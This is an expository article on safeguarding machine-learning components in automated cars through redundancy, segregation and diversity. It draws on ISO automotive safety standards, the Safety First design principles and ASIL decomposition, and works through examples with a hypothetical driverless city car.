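# Redundancy and segregation as safeguards for machine-learning components in cars

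## Why a car with a learned component needs safeguards around it

Automated cars, and many ordinary cars with driver assistance, depend on *learned components*, which are parts of the vehicle's software whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. A typical one picks out pedestrians in camera images. A learned component will sometimes be wrong even when nothing in it is broken, so engineers design the rest of the car to catch or contain its errors. They rely mainly on two ideas much older than neural networks. *Redundancy* gives the car more than one means of performing or checking a function, so that it can tolerate the loss or error of one. *Segregation* keeps parts apart, physically or in function,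 so that a failure in one cannot spread to another or disable it.

An imaginary driverless city car, with figures invented for the arithmetic, travels at up to 50 km/h. Its hazard is that it fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres every second. If its brakes take hold half a second after a person comes into view and then slow it at 7 metres per second squared, it travels 6.9 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). It stops in about 21 metres, so it does not hit a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead. If the software recognises that pedestrian one second late, the car has only about 4 metres left in which to brake, and it hits the person at roughly 42 km/h.

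A driver watches the road and can brake when the software does not. The city car has no driver, so its designers have to build in something to take the driver's place.

### From sensor to brake

Engineers commonly describe automated driving as a sequence of sensing, planning and acting. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) deliver raw signals, and perception software turns them into a description of the scene, such as a road edge, a cyclist or a person about to leave the kerb. Planning software chooses a path and a speed. Control software converts these into commands for the steering, the motor and the brakes.

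Learned components are concentrated at the front of this chain. The typical architecture in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight computer-vision components in the perception stage, each specialised for particular sensors and detection tasks. Their outputs go to a fusion module, which merges them into one picture, and to a module that works out where the car is while mapping its surroundings. Developers may train these two modules as well. They can build the planner and the controller, which come later in the chain, by conventional methods, machine learning or a mixture of the two. Some developers instead train a single model to turn sensor data directly into driving commands.

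Suppose the city car has a learned pedestrian detector, a conventional planner and a conventional brake controller. If the detector misses a pedestrian and reports an empty road, the car will run that person over even though the planner and controller both respond correctly to the report. A good planner can reduce the effect of some perception errors. For instance, the National Academies recommend that if the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the vehicle slow down and move closer until it can. But this gives no protection when the detector reports nothing, because the planner has no doubtful object to respond to.

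### Three ways for a function to fail

A *random hardware fault* occurs in one physical part at an unpredictable moment, such as when a solder joint cracks, a memory cell flips its value, or the camera's power supply fails. Other cars built to the same design are unaffected.

A *systematic fault* is a mistake in the design or the code, such as a programmer confusing metres with feet or forgetting that a counter can overflow. Every car built to that design contains the mistake, which appears whenever the right conditions recur and remains until somebody corrects the design.

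A *functional insufficiency* is a limit in specification or performance that leads to wrong behaviour although nothing is broken. A network can give a wrong answer even when the hardware works, the code has no bugs, and it computes exactly what it was trained to compute. The International Organization for Standardization's standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists among the causes an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to changing sensor inputs or conditions. It identifies functions that use machine learning as particularly exposed. In what seems to be a recent example, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke may confuse its vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*).

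The second and third kinds are not sharply separated. The standard, ISO 21448, acknowledges that one could interpret an insufficiency as a systematic fault, but it distinguishes the two for a practical reason. An engineer looking for faults assumes that the intended function is safe and looks for departures from it. A detector that overlooks an unusual pedestrian may not have departed from its intended function, so the engineer can find no fault even though the car is dangerous.

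### One missed pedestrian and two identical copies

A track test shows what an insufficiency can look like. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, describes driving three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark. When the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow under any of the three levels of street lighting. The Subaru Forester stopped in every run but one, in which it slowed by 82%.

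Some of the other results are counterintuitive. With the dummy in white, the Honda lost 95% of its speed under weak street lighting but only 62% when the lighting was twice as bright. Strips of this kind help human drivers, who recognise the pattern of moving limbs as a person. IIHS could not say why the two systems struggled. The fault could lie in the camera, the recogniser or the logic behind it, so the test does not show that a neural network was to blame. These were also driver-assistance systems, which rely on a human driver to respond when they miss something. Still, the failure was repeatable, nothing suggests that the cars were broken, and a designer would have been unlikely to predict it without testing.

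Suppose the city car meets the same pedestrian and its detector has the same blind spot. The traditional remedy for unreliable equipment is a second copy. In a *lockstep* computer, two processors run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs at every cycle. If one processor develops a random fault, the outputs differ and the circuit detects the mismatch. If each processor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a random fault in a given hour (another invented figure), and the faults are independent, the chance that both are hit in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

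Multiplying the two processors' fault probabilities is valid only because a fault in one makes a fault in the other no more likely. In general, the probability that copies A and B both fail is the probability that A fails times the probability that B fails *given that A has failed*. If the city car's detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, a second copy of the same network run on the same image will miss the same people, because it performs the same calculation on the same numbers. The second factor is therefore 1, and the pair still misses one pedestrian in 10,000, rather than the one in 100 million that squaring the figure would give. The comparison circuit also raises no alarm, because the two answers match.

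If each copy of the network has its own camera, the two copies receive slightly different images and may disagree on a borderline case. Separate cameras are unlikely to help with someone whose appearance the network handles badly from every angle.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines a *common-cause failure* as the failure of two or more elements from a single event or root cause, and a *common-mode failure* as a common-cause failure in which the elements fail in the same manner. In one of its examples, which doesn't involve machine learning, a system compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors fail together and their readings stay less than 5 °C apart, the system doesn't detect the failure.

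The same reasoning applies to a fleet, where every car runs the same software. On 9 November 2026 the American road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo robotaxis, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The cars had been passing school buses while the buses' red lights were flashing, and most of the incidents came after Waymo reported that its software remedy had reached every affected vehicle. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Adding more cars with the same software would not have protected against the problem, whether its root cause was a coding mistake or an insufficiency.

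### Why nobody can simply inspect the network

Engineers normally develop safety-critical code by writing down what a component must do, refining that into a design and then into code, and checking each step against the one before. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how this procedure applies to learned components. It fails early, when engineers try to refine the requirements. "Identify pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement, but no one can turn it into a complete set of rules, because people themselves understand a category like *pedestrian* partly through examples. Engineers can still write a partial specification. For example, a rule that pedestrians are under nine feet tall can remove some false detections, but it can't find a person the network has missed.

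A learned component's training examples take the place of a written specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible camera image paired with every possible lidar scan. Dangerous situations also tend to be rare, and training favours common cases. A network may even give right answers for the wrong reason. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to use snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

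Engineers cannot fill the gap by reading the finished network, because what it has learned is spread across its adjustable numbers and no line in it corresponds to "reflective strips". Salay and colleagues reviewed the software techniques in ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in road vehicles, and found that some carry over to learned components. Testers can still inject faults, for example by breaking links in the network. A code walk-through, in which reviewers go through a program step by step, needs adapting first, and a rule against reusing variable names has no meaning for a network. Retraining, even on unchanged data, can produce a structurally different network, so engineers cannot simply apply an earlier safety assessment to the new version.

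Mathematical proof is of limited use so far. Researchers can prove that a network's answer will stay the same under certain small changes to the pixels, but the National Academies describe these methods as highly restrictive and unable to handle large networks. Developers therefore have to rely on testing, which can estimate the error rate but not reduce it to zero.

The National Academies recommend that every learned component have a *novelty detector*, which warns when the network encounters something unfamiliar, but they also explain why the detector will sometimes fail. A network learns to represent only the features its training task required. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some other way, the network may treat it as familiar and give no warning.

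Part of the safety burden therefore moves from the component to the system around it. When designers choose an accuracy target for the detector, they explicitly weigh collecting more data against handling the remaining errors elsewhere in the car. Salay and colleagues thought more or better training data alone was unlikely ever to make the error rate acceptable for functions that demand the most rigour. They proposed that the standard require fault tolerance, such as several pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, or a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviours within which the learned component must stay.

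Safeguards are only part of the solution, however. The National Academies also conclude that learned components themselves need redesigning so that they maintain a verified level of accuracy across all intended conditions. This seems right, because a city taxi whose safeguards had to overrule a poor detector every few minutes would be useless even if it injured nobody.

### What the three standards cover

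**ISO 26262** covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction because of random hardware faults or systematic faults. It grades the necessary rigour by *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. The 2018 edition is still in force, but its successor is being drafted. The new text of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* went out for a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope expressly excludes the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems.

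**ISO 21448** covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, including those exposed when people misuse a system in foreseeable ways. The 2022 edition is current, and ISO began studying a working draft for the next one on 3 July 2026.

**ISO/PAS 8800:2024**, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adapts both older standards to AI elements, chiefly those that use machine learning. It guides each project in building its own *assurance argument*, a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the AI element is safe enough. It does not set detailed requirements because applications differ so much and the technology changes so fast. ISO has already marked it for revision. Two parts of a new ISO series were added to the responsible committee's work programme on 7 October 2026: *Road Vehicles — AI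 Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements.

In the city car, ISO 26262 covers a dead camera. ISO 21448 covers a working camera whose detector misses a pedestrian wearing reflective strips, and the argument that the detector is still good enough to use would follow ISO/PAS 8800. An investigation of a real miss may need all three standards, since the cause is not known at the start.

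### Redundancy, segregation and diversity in an ordinary car

Drivers already rely on redundancy whenever they press the brake pedal. The pedal works two separate hydraulic circuits, so if one leaks, the other still slows the car. The fuse box is an example of segregation. Each fuse protects its own circuit, so a short in the radio disables the radio but leaves the headlights on.

The two brake circuits, however, use the same kind of fluid. If that fluid has absorbed water and boils on a long descent, both circuits can fade at once. A parking brake that works by a steel cable does not depend on the fluid. This is an example of *diversity*, which means building redundant systems differently so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the automotive chip maker Microchip, gives the electronic example of transmitting information with both analogue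 and digital signals.

For the city car, the equivalent of a second brake circuit is a second *channel*, a chain of sensors, computing and software that can perform or check a function by itself. A channel that used radar and a few simple rules about obstacles ahead might brake for the pedestrian whom the camera network had missed, because reflective strips have little effect on radar. A second network with different training might also do so, though researchers have found that separately trained networks still share some of their mistakes. Either channel would need its own protection, because if it shared a power supply or a computer with the learned component, a single power failure or overload could disable both, however different their designs.

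## Turning a list of safety principles into design guidelines

A radar channel with its own power supply might detect the pedestrian whom the city car's detector misses, but the designers need a reason to choose that remedy and a way to tell whether it is enough. They usually start from a published list of safety principles. A principle such as "a failure must not cause harm" is too general to build from, so they derive *guidelines* from it, which are specific enough that one person can follow them and another can check the result.

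### Four strategies and a nuclear rule

The philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson compared safety practice across many branches of engineering and sorted it into four strategies: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) applied these strategies to machine-learning components.

Varshney first separates two things that a safety engineer has to reduce. *Risk* is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. *Epistemic uncertainty* is ignorance of the probabilities. Ordinary training lowers the average error over a set of examples, which reduces risk if the examples resemble the streets where the car will drive, but it does little about uncertainty. If the city car's training images include nobody in reflective strips, the detector's answer for such a person depends on the network's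 built-in tendencies rather than on evidence, and an engineer could not tell this from an average of one miss in 10,000.

*Inherently safe design* removes the hazard instead of controlling it. Leaving hydrogen out of an airship, for example, removes the danger that the gas will ignite. For machine learning, Varshney proposes models that people can understand and inputs that are causally linked to the answer, and accepts that accuracy may suffer. Explaining a complicated network afterwards does not make it inherently safe because, as *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) points out, the explanation is not the rule that the network actually uses. The city car can probably come closest to inherent safety through measures outside the network, such as driving slowly or avoiding streets with pedestrians.

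*Safety reserves* are capacity beyond what the job needs. The city car stops in about 21 metres when 25 are available, so its safety factor (the ratio) is 1.2 and its safety margin (the difference) is about 4 metres. Varshney applies the same two measures to learning. Let θ stand for whatever the designer does not know about the world, R(h, θ) for the expected error of model h if the world is like θ, and R\*(θ) for the lowest error any model could reach there. The designer then looks for a model for which the largest value of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ), or of R(h, θ) − R\*(θ), over all plausible θ is small. This means judging the detector on the worst streets it might meet rather than on the average street.

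A system with *safe fail*, such as a circuit with a fuse or a boiler with a safety valve, remains safe when it stops working. A learned component can have a *reject option*, declining to answer when its confidence is low and leaving the case to a person, but the city car has no such person. Varshney warns that the usual measure of confidence, distance from the boundary between two categories, means little where the training data had few or no examples. *Procedural safeguards*, such as audits, training and posted warnings, are useful before and after a journey but can't stop a car when someone steps into the road.

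Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) applied the four strategies to cars in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*. They judged inherently safe AI to be far off and concentrated on two of the others. For safe fail, they surveyed error detectors, which monitor a network while it runs. For safety margins, they surveyed ways to narrow the gap between a network's performance in training and on the open road. Their examples of safe fail hand control back to a driver, so they don't transfer directly to the city car. Some detectors are also slow. One that they describe runs a steering network 128 times to estimate its uncertainty. If each run took 5 milliseconds and the runs happened one after another, the estimate would take 0.64 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel almost 9 metres.

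None of the four strategies is about having a second channel. A radar that can brake the car when the camera fails is partly a reserve and partly a way of failing safely, but none of them covers how to keep the radar from failing along with the camera. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* covers this for the nuclear industry in a single principle, EDR.2, which says designers should use redundancy, diversity and segregation as appropriate.

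Redundancy, diversity and segregation each cover a gap that the others leave. A spare cooling pump from another maker doesn't share the first pump's design flaw, but one fire can still destroy both unless a wall stands between them. A car has far less room for such walls, because the main system and its backup have to fit into a body a few metres long.

### From twelve principles to a generic architecture

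In *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, work through a complete derivation of design guidelines for automated cars. They start from a single aim recommended by a German ethics commission, a *positive risk balance*, which means that automated cars should be safer than average human drivers. They accept that a car may do slightly worse than a human in rare situations if the overall balance stays positive. Under this aim they set twelve principles, collected mainly from public authorities and consumer associations.

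| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Safe operation | Compensate for the loss of safety-related parts, and reach a safe state |
| Safety layer | Recognise the system's limits and react so as to minimise risk |
| Operational design domain | Notice when conditions exceed those the system can handle, and cope with typical situations inside them |
| Behaviour in traffic | Obey traffic rules and behave in ways other road users can understand and predict |
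| User responsibility | Make clear what the user must still do, and check that the user is fit to do it |
| Vehicle-initiated handover | Ask clearly for a takeover, and minimise risk if nobody responds |
| Operator-initiated handover | Switch automation on or off only after an explicit action |
| Interdependency of operator and system | Allow for the effects of automation on the driver, including just after it ends |
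| Data recording | Record the system's status when an incident happens |
| Security | Protect the system from attack |
| Passive safety | Protect occupants in new kinds of crash and new seating positions |
| Safety assessment | Verify and validate that the car meets its safety goals |

The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers design the automated function.

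Wood and colleagues derive thirteen *capabilities* from the principles and from the fields of functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity. Seven are "fail-safe" and have codes beginning with FS. FS_1 to FS_6 follow the driving task: determine the car's location, perceive relevant objects, predict what they will do, make a lawful plan that avoids collisions, carry it out, and communicate with other road users. FS_7 is to determine when the car's normal performance falls short.

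The other six capabilities are "fail-degraded". The car must ensure the operator can control it (FD_1), detect when its degraded mode is unavailable (FD_2), change modes safely and with the operator's awareness (FD_3), react to failures and poor performance by degrading (FD_4), reduce its performance further if something fails in the degraded mode (FD_5), and drive in that mode within tighter limits (FD_6). The car may give up a fail-safe capability because the loss matters little or a fail-degraded capability covers it. A fail-degraded capability must keep working at some level through a failure until the system can safely switch off.

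A *traceability matrix* then links the two lists in a grid, with a row for each capability, a column for each principle, and a cross wherever the two connect. An empty column would mean that nothing in the car serves that principle, and an empty row would mean that the capability has no purpose. The grid has 55 crosses in 156 cells. Thirteen of them are in the safety assessment column, since every capability needs testing. FD_3, on changing modes, has eight crosses, while perceiving objects has only three. These counts don't rank the capabilities by importance, because a car that cannot perceive pedestrians is dangerous however well it changes modes. The grid also omits the reasoning behind each cross, so a reviewer who doubts one has to reconstruct that reasoning.

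Wood and colleagues next define twenty *elements*, which are logical building blocks such as sensors, sensor fusion, drive planning, motion control and power supply. For each capability, they draw the chain of elements that provides it. In the chain for perceiving objects, for instance, sensor fusion combines sensor readings with the car's own motion and its position on a map. They join all the chains into one generic architecture, add monitors, and allow for several copies of an element. Finally, they check that every capability has elements to carry it out and that every element serves at least one capability.

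### One principle followed down to the parts

Under the safe-operation principle, the loss of a safety-related function or component "shall not lead to a safety-related situation". For the city car, this means that losing the ability to detect pedestrians must not lead to hitting one. Capabilities FS_7, FD_2 and FD_4 relate most directly to this requirement.

FS_7 comes first because the car can't respond to a loss it hasn't detected. Wood and colleagues list random and systematic failures among the causes of poor performance, along with technological limitations, environmental conditions and human misuse. FS_7 therefore covers both a dead camera and a working camera whose detector misses a pedestrian. *Monitors* provide this capability. They check whether an element or the whole system has crossed a defined boundary, and they must detect the crossing early enough for the car to react safely.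 A dead camera clearly crosses such a boundary, but a monitor can detect a missed pedestrian only if it has another source of information about what is on the road.

FD_2 applies to the degraded mode that the car relies on after a failure. If the city car's radar channel fails unnoticed, the car drives normally until the camera also fails, and then it has nothing to fall back on. A monitor therefore checks the degraded mode continuously, even while the car isn't using it.

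FD_4 is the reaction, which must happen within a time limit. Monitors report to a *mode manager*, which decides whether the car continues as before, continues with restrictions or stops. Wood and colleagues describe choosing the right degradation for every combination of failures as a demanding task. One of their worked examples, the Urban Pilot, is a driverless fleet car much like the city car. In its restricted mode, it keeps its lane at no more than 15 km/h. At that speed the city car, with the same half-second delay and the same brakes, would stop in 3.3 metres instead of 21. Its degraded channel could therefore have a much shorter sensing range than its main one.

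A degraded mode is useless if the failure that triggers it also disables the elements it needs. Wood and colleagues conclude that the system should keep at least a degraded capability when any single element is unavailable, so they add redundant elements. Their diagram for a motorway car includes a second chain, with its own mode manager, that runs from a separate set of sensors through fusion, prediction and planning to a second set of actuators.

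The principle ends with two recommendations: redundant elements should be "separated by design" to avoid dependent failure, and diversity "could be considered" to avoid common-cause failure. The weaker wording for diversity seems wrong for learned components, because separating two identical detectors does not stop them from missing the same pedestrian. Wood and colleagues are firmer about sensors and want at least two measurement technologies, if not three. A guideline should require diversity for a channel that has to catch a network's mistakes.

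### What ISO kept and what it changed

ISO adopted much of this derivation in its 2020 technical report ISO/TR 4804, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems*. ISO numbered the twelve principles and kept the thirteen capabilities under the same codes, though it reworded some, such as FD_6. It also made avoiding unreasonable risk an aim alongside the positive risk balance. This may matter for pedestrians, because a fleet could have a better average safety record than human drivers and still be unreasonably dangerous to people crossing in the dark.

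In April 2025 ISO withdrew the report and replaced it with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*. The specification gives developers objectives and requirements to meet as well as advice. They define the automated feature, choose criteria for acceptable risk, derive safety requirements and then design. The principles remain, in their own annex, but ISO now presents safety capabilities and design elements under headings that begin "Example solution". Deriving capabilities from the principles, and elements from the capabilities, is therefore now one way of meeting the requirements.

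ISO also gave more attention to factors outside the automated driving system. Designers have to state their assumptions about, for example, the organisation running a robotaxi service or the instructions for first responders. If the city car's safety case relies on somebody cleaning the radar every night, designers now have to include that assumption in the argument.

The meaning of *minimal risk condition* also changed. Wood and colleagues' 2019 definition includes restricted driving and a takeover by the driver. ISO's 2025 definition is a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of an incident when the trip cannot or should not continue. A city car moving at 15 km/h has reached a minimal risk condition under the 2019 definition but not under the 2025 one. Designers who copy a guideline from the older document should check which meaning it uses. The ISO specification exempts systems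 that were already in operation or development when it appeared, and ISO marked it for revision in December 2025.

### Starting from the functional safety standards instead

In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) assume that engineers have already analysed the hazards and given a learned component a safety requirement with a grade of rigour. They ask how the component could satisfy ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. They believe that these standards do not allow a safety requirement with an explicit probability of not being met, and a learned component can rarely satisfy any other kind. They propose five *technical safety concepts* to address this problem.

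The most familiar safeguard is a *safety monitor* outside the learned component. It checks the component's output or the actuators' response. In a dangerous situation, it stops the component or substitutes a safe value. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, engineers can treat the learned component as having no safety role and develop it under ordinary quality management. The monitor must then meet the full safety grade first assigned to the component.

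Another concept is to use at least three *redundant learned components*. Under ISO 26262, a combination of three or more independent hardware faults counts as a "safe fault" and needs no further measures. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that simultaneous wrong outputs from three learned components might count in the same way. The components would need different kinds of input, or else different models, training data and development teams.

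This argument depends heavily on the detectors' misses being independent. If each of three detectors misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the misses are independent, all three miss the same person once in a trillion encounters. Now suppose that one in every 100 of each detector's misses involves a person whom the other two also miss (an invented figure). All three then miss the same person at least once in a million encounters, a million times more often than in the first calculation. Using different teams and data makes shared misses less likely but doesn't rule them out.

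The remaining three concepts concern evidence about the component and do not change how the car is arranged. They are an *assessment of its development process*, a *quantitative evaluation of its dangerous failure rate*, and a record that it is *proven in use*. For the process assessment, Morikawa and Matsubara considered four techniques for explaining a network's behaviour. None fully covered any of the activities the standards require, such as specifying requirements or inspecting the internal workings. A record of use loses much of its value whenever developers retrain the network.

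Morikawa and Matsubara criticise *Safety First* for having no clear correspondence with the functional safety standards and no quantitative criteria. That is fair, since a designer cannot learn from the twelve principles how low a channel's failure rate must be. However, the five concepts apply only after someone has written the safety requirement, so they would not reveal that it had overlooked fog or the behaviour of a passenger. The two approaches fit together fairly well, because the principles help designers find what the car must do, and the concepts help them show that a learned component, or a monitor next to it, does it.

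### A template and two guidelines for the city car

A usable guideline can have as few as five entries. The *principle served* gives the reason for the guideline, so a later engineer knows what would be lost by deleting it. The *failure addressed* identifies the problem, so a remedy for broken hardware isn't mistaken for one that addresses a functional insufficiency. The *condition of use* states when the guideline applies and what the car does when it cannot comply. The *required design feature* is what the designer builds, and the *evidence* is what a tester must produce. The figures below are invented.

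| Entry | Redundancy guideline | Segregation guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Principle served | Losing a safety-related function must not create a hazard | Redundant elements must not fail together because of a link between them |
| Failure addressed | The camera detector misses a pedestrian although nothing is broken, or the camera fails | An overload, crash or electrical fault in the detector's computer delays or disables the radar channel |
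| Condition of use | Whenever the car drives itself faster than 15 km/h. Without a working radar channel, it slows to 15 km/h and heads for a safe place to stop | Whenever the car drives itself, including while it changes modes or restarts a computer |
| Required design feature | A radar channel that uses no camera images and no learned part, and that can brake by itself for a person 25 metres ahead | A separate processor, power supply and link to the brakes for the radar channel. The detector cannot write to that channel's memory or cancel its braking request |
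| Evidence | In 300 trials with pedestrians whom the detector misses, the radar channel stops the car in time every time | With the detector's computer overloaded, short-circuited or sending faulty messages, the brakes still take hold within half a second in every trial |

The 300 trials in the redundancy guideline are meant to show that the radar channel misses no more than one in 100 of the pedestrians the detector misses. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the two together then miss no more than one in a million. A radar channel that missed one in 100 would have about a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05), so roughly 300 clean trials support the one-in-100 limit with 95% confidence. Waiting for the detector to miss 300 people by chance would take about three million encounters, so testers have to look for misses deliberately, for example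 by dressing dummies in reflective strips. The result then depends on which cases they choose. Radar works best on moving objects that reflect it well, so the trials should include somebody standing still.

The half-second limit in the segregation guideline comes from the stopping distance. When a person steps out 25 metres ahead, the city car can stop with about 4.3 metres to spare, a distance it covers in 0.3 seconds at 50 km/h. If an overloaded computer delayed the radar channel's braking request for longer than this, the car would hit the person even though the radar had detected them. A tester who checked only whether the radar channel survived the overload would miss this delay. A dependent failure analysis looks for other links between the channels, such as a shared clock or connector.

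The condition of use in the redundancy guideline has a weakness. When the radar fails, the car continues at 15 km/h using only its camera. The detector still misses the same people, so the car would still hit them, though at a lower speed. A designer could instead require an immediate stop, but that has its own dangers.

### Conflicts, gaps and a case the derivation leaves out

The safe-operation principle contains two conflicting requirements. When something important fails, the car has to bring itself to a safe state and keep the failure from creating a hazard. Many machines can meet both requirements by switching off, but a car that stops on a level crossing meets neither, and one that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. The Urban Pilot has separate manoeuvres for such cases. In one, it slows to 15 km/h and stops at the next safe place, away from railway tracks and junctions.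 In another, it stops immediately, without collision avoidance.

The twelve principles do not rank these manoeuvres. Wood and colleagues acknowledge the wider conflict between safety and availability. A car that stops at every uncertainty is rarely available, but ignoring uncertainty to keep it always available would not be safe enough. They found no standard that adequately covers how to balance the two. Each project therefore has to settle the conflict itself, and the condition of use is the natural place to record the decision so that others can challenge it.

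The principles also leave most of the design open. One engineer could satisfy "separated by design" with two chips on the same circuit board, and another with two computers at opposite ends of the car. One might choose a doer/checker arrangement, in which a simpler channel can veto the main one, and the other a vote among three channels. Both could complete the traceability matrix. Wood and colleagues left this freedom deliberately. They set neither a minimum nor a maximum standard, and they describe the capabilities as necessary but not sufficient for safe operation. A complete matrix is therefore only weak evidence that the car is safe, although it is good evidence that somebody considered every principle.

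Even a well-chosen design can miss something that nobody has imagined. Wood and colleagues admit that no one can foresee every combination of sun angle and pedestrians' clothing. Guidelines start from failures that engineers can name, so engineers have to look for the rest by testing on the road and in simulation, and they should add or change guidelines based on what they find.

The derivation is poorly suited to cars that use *end-to-end* networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Wood and colleagues exclude these networks in their appendix on neural networks and recommend a modular architecture, in which a learned component does a limited job, such as locating objects in three dimensions. Much of their method relies on this division, because engineers assign capabilities to separate elements and attach monitors to them. If the city car had one network from camera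 to brake command, a monitor might have no list of detected pedestrians to compare with the radar's.

The two guidelines for the city car would mostly still apply after the change, since a radar channel can brake regardless of how the network reached its decision. The evidence for redundancy would need rewriting, because testers could no longer select the pedestrians the detector had missed and would have to use those the car had failed to brake for.

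## Deciding how much safety each part must carry

The redundancy guideline for the city car lets the radar channel miss one in 100 of the pedestrians whom the detector misses. Somebody has to justify that figure and decide how rigorously to develop each channel. Both tasks start from the hazard to people in and around the car, before anyone has chosen a sensor or network.

### Rating the hazard

Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3*, engineers first define the system, then look for situations in which a malfunction could hurt someone, classify each of these *hazardous events*, and write *safety goals* to prevent them. They rate each event for severity, exposure and controllability. *Severity* runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that may well be fatal. *Exposure* runs from E1, for situations a car very rarely encounters, to E4, for those it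 encounters on almost every trip. *Controllability* runs from C1, where nearly everyone could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than nine in ten people could.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL. Adding their digits gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM, where ordinary quality management is enough.

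If the city car fails to brake for a pedestrian, an impact at 42 km/h can kill, so the severity is S3. People cross city streets all day, so the exposure is E4. The car has no driver to step in, and a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h has 1.8 seconds to get out of the way, so the controllability is C3. The digits add up to 10, which is ASIL D. With an attentive driver, the controllability might be C2, and the hazard would drop to ASIL C. *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*, from the car-parts supplier Aptiv, describes a milder failure in which the speedometer shows zero from the moment the car starts. The driver can easily notice this and drive cautiously or call a tow truck, so the event could rate as QM.

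Engineers rate the hazard as though the car had no safeguards. Analysts studying a lane-keeping system for NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, left redundant and diverse sensors out of the hazard analysis and considered them only when writing safety requirements. They also advised repeating the analysis once designers had chosen their safeguards, in case these created new hazards. In the city car, a radar channel that can brake by itself can also brake when there is no obstacle, and the car behind may hit the city car. This hazard needs its own rating and safety goal.

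The safety goal "brake in time for a pedestrian in the car's path" now has a rating of ASIL D, the strictest level, and so does every requirement that engineers derive from it. By default, the camera, the learned detector, the planner and the brake controller must all meet that level.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted how many of the 83 software methods in ISO 26262 would remain usable if a program had no specification or if nobody could read it, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. For a readable program with no specification, about half of the verification and testing methods remained. For a fully specified program that nobody could read, 97% of the testing methods remained but only 26% of the verification methods. This is a serious problem for a pedestrian detector, which nobody can read and which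 has a partial specification at best.

### Splitting level D between two channels

ISO 26262 lets engineers lower the level through *ASIL decomposition*. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) describes this as breaking one safety requirement into redundant requirements, each of which achieves the safety goal independently. Engineers assign these requirements to separate elements, which may be developed to lower levels. The standard permits three splits of level D. Each resulting level keeps the original in brackets, as in B(D), because engineers must still integrate the two elements with the rigour of level D.

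| Split | Learned detector | Radar channel | What the split asks of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| C(D) + A(D) | A | C | Some safety evidence, at the lowest level |
| B(D) + B(D) | B | B | As much safety evidence as the radar channel |
| D(D) + QM(D) | QM | D | No safety evidence, only ordinary quality management |

If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, each split adds up to 4. This is only a memory aid, since the levels are not probabilities and nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

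Designers can also assign C to the detector and A to the radar channel, but then the component that is harder to verify must meet the higher level. Splitting the requirement evenly, as B + B, helps less than it seems to. Salay and Czarnecki found that the share of usable methods hardly varied from one ASIL to another. Moving the detector from D to B therefore reduces the rigour required, but about the same proportion of the methods remains unusable.

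D + QM avoids this difficulty. The detector contributes no safety evidence, so its developers can use any network they like and retrain it without redoing the level D work, as long as it cannot disturb the radar channel. However, the radar channel must achieve the safety goal alone, even if the detector reports an empty road at the worst possible moment. This trade-off is worthwhile when the safety check is much easier than the detector's task. For example, a radar channel only has to detect that something solid is in the way, without recognising it as a person. The approach is a poor choice if the conventional channel has to distinguish objects as well as the network does.

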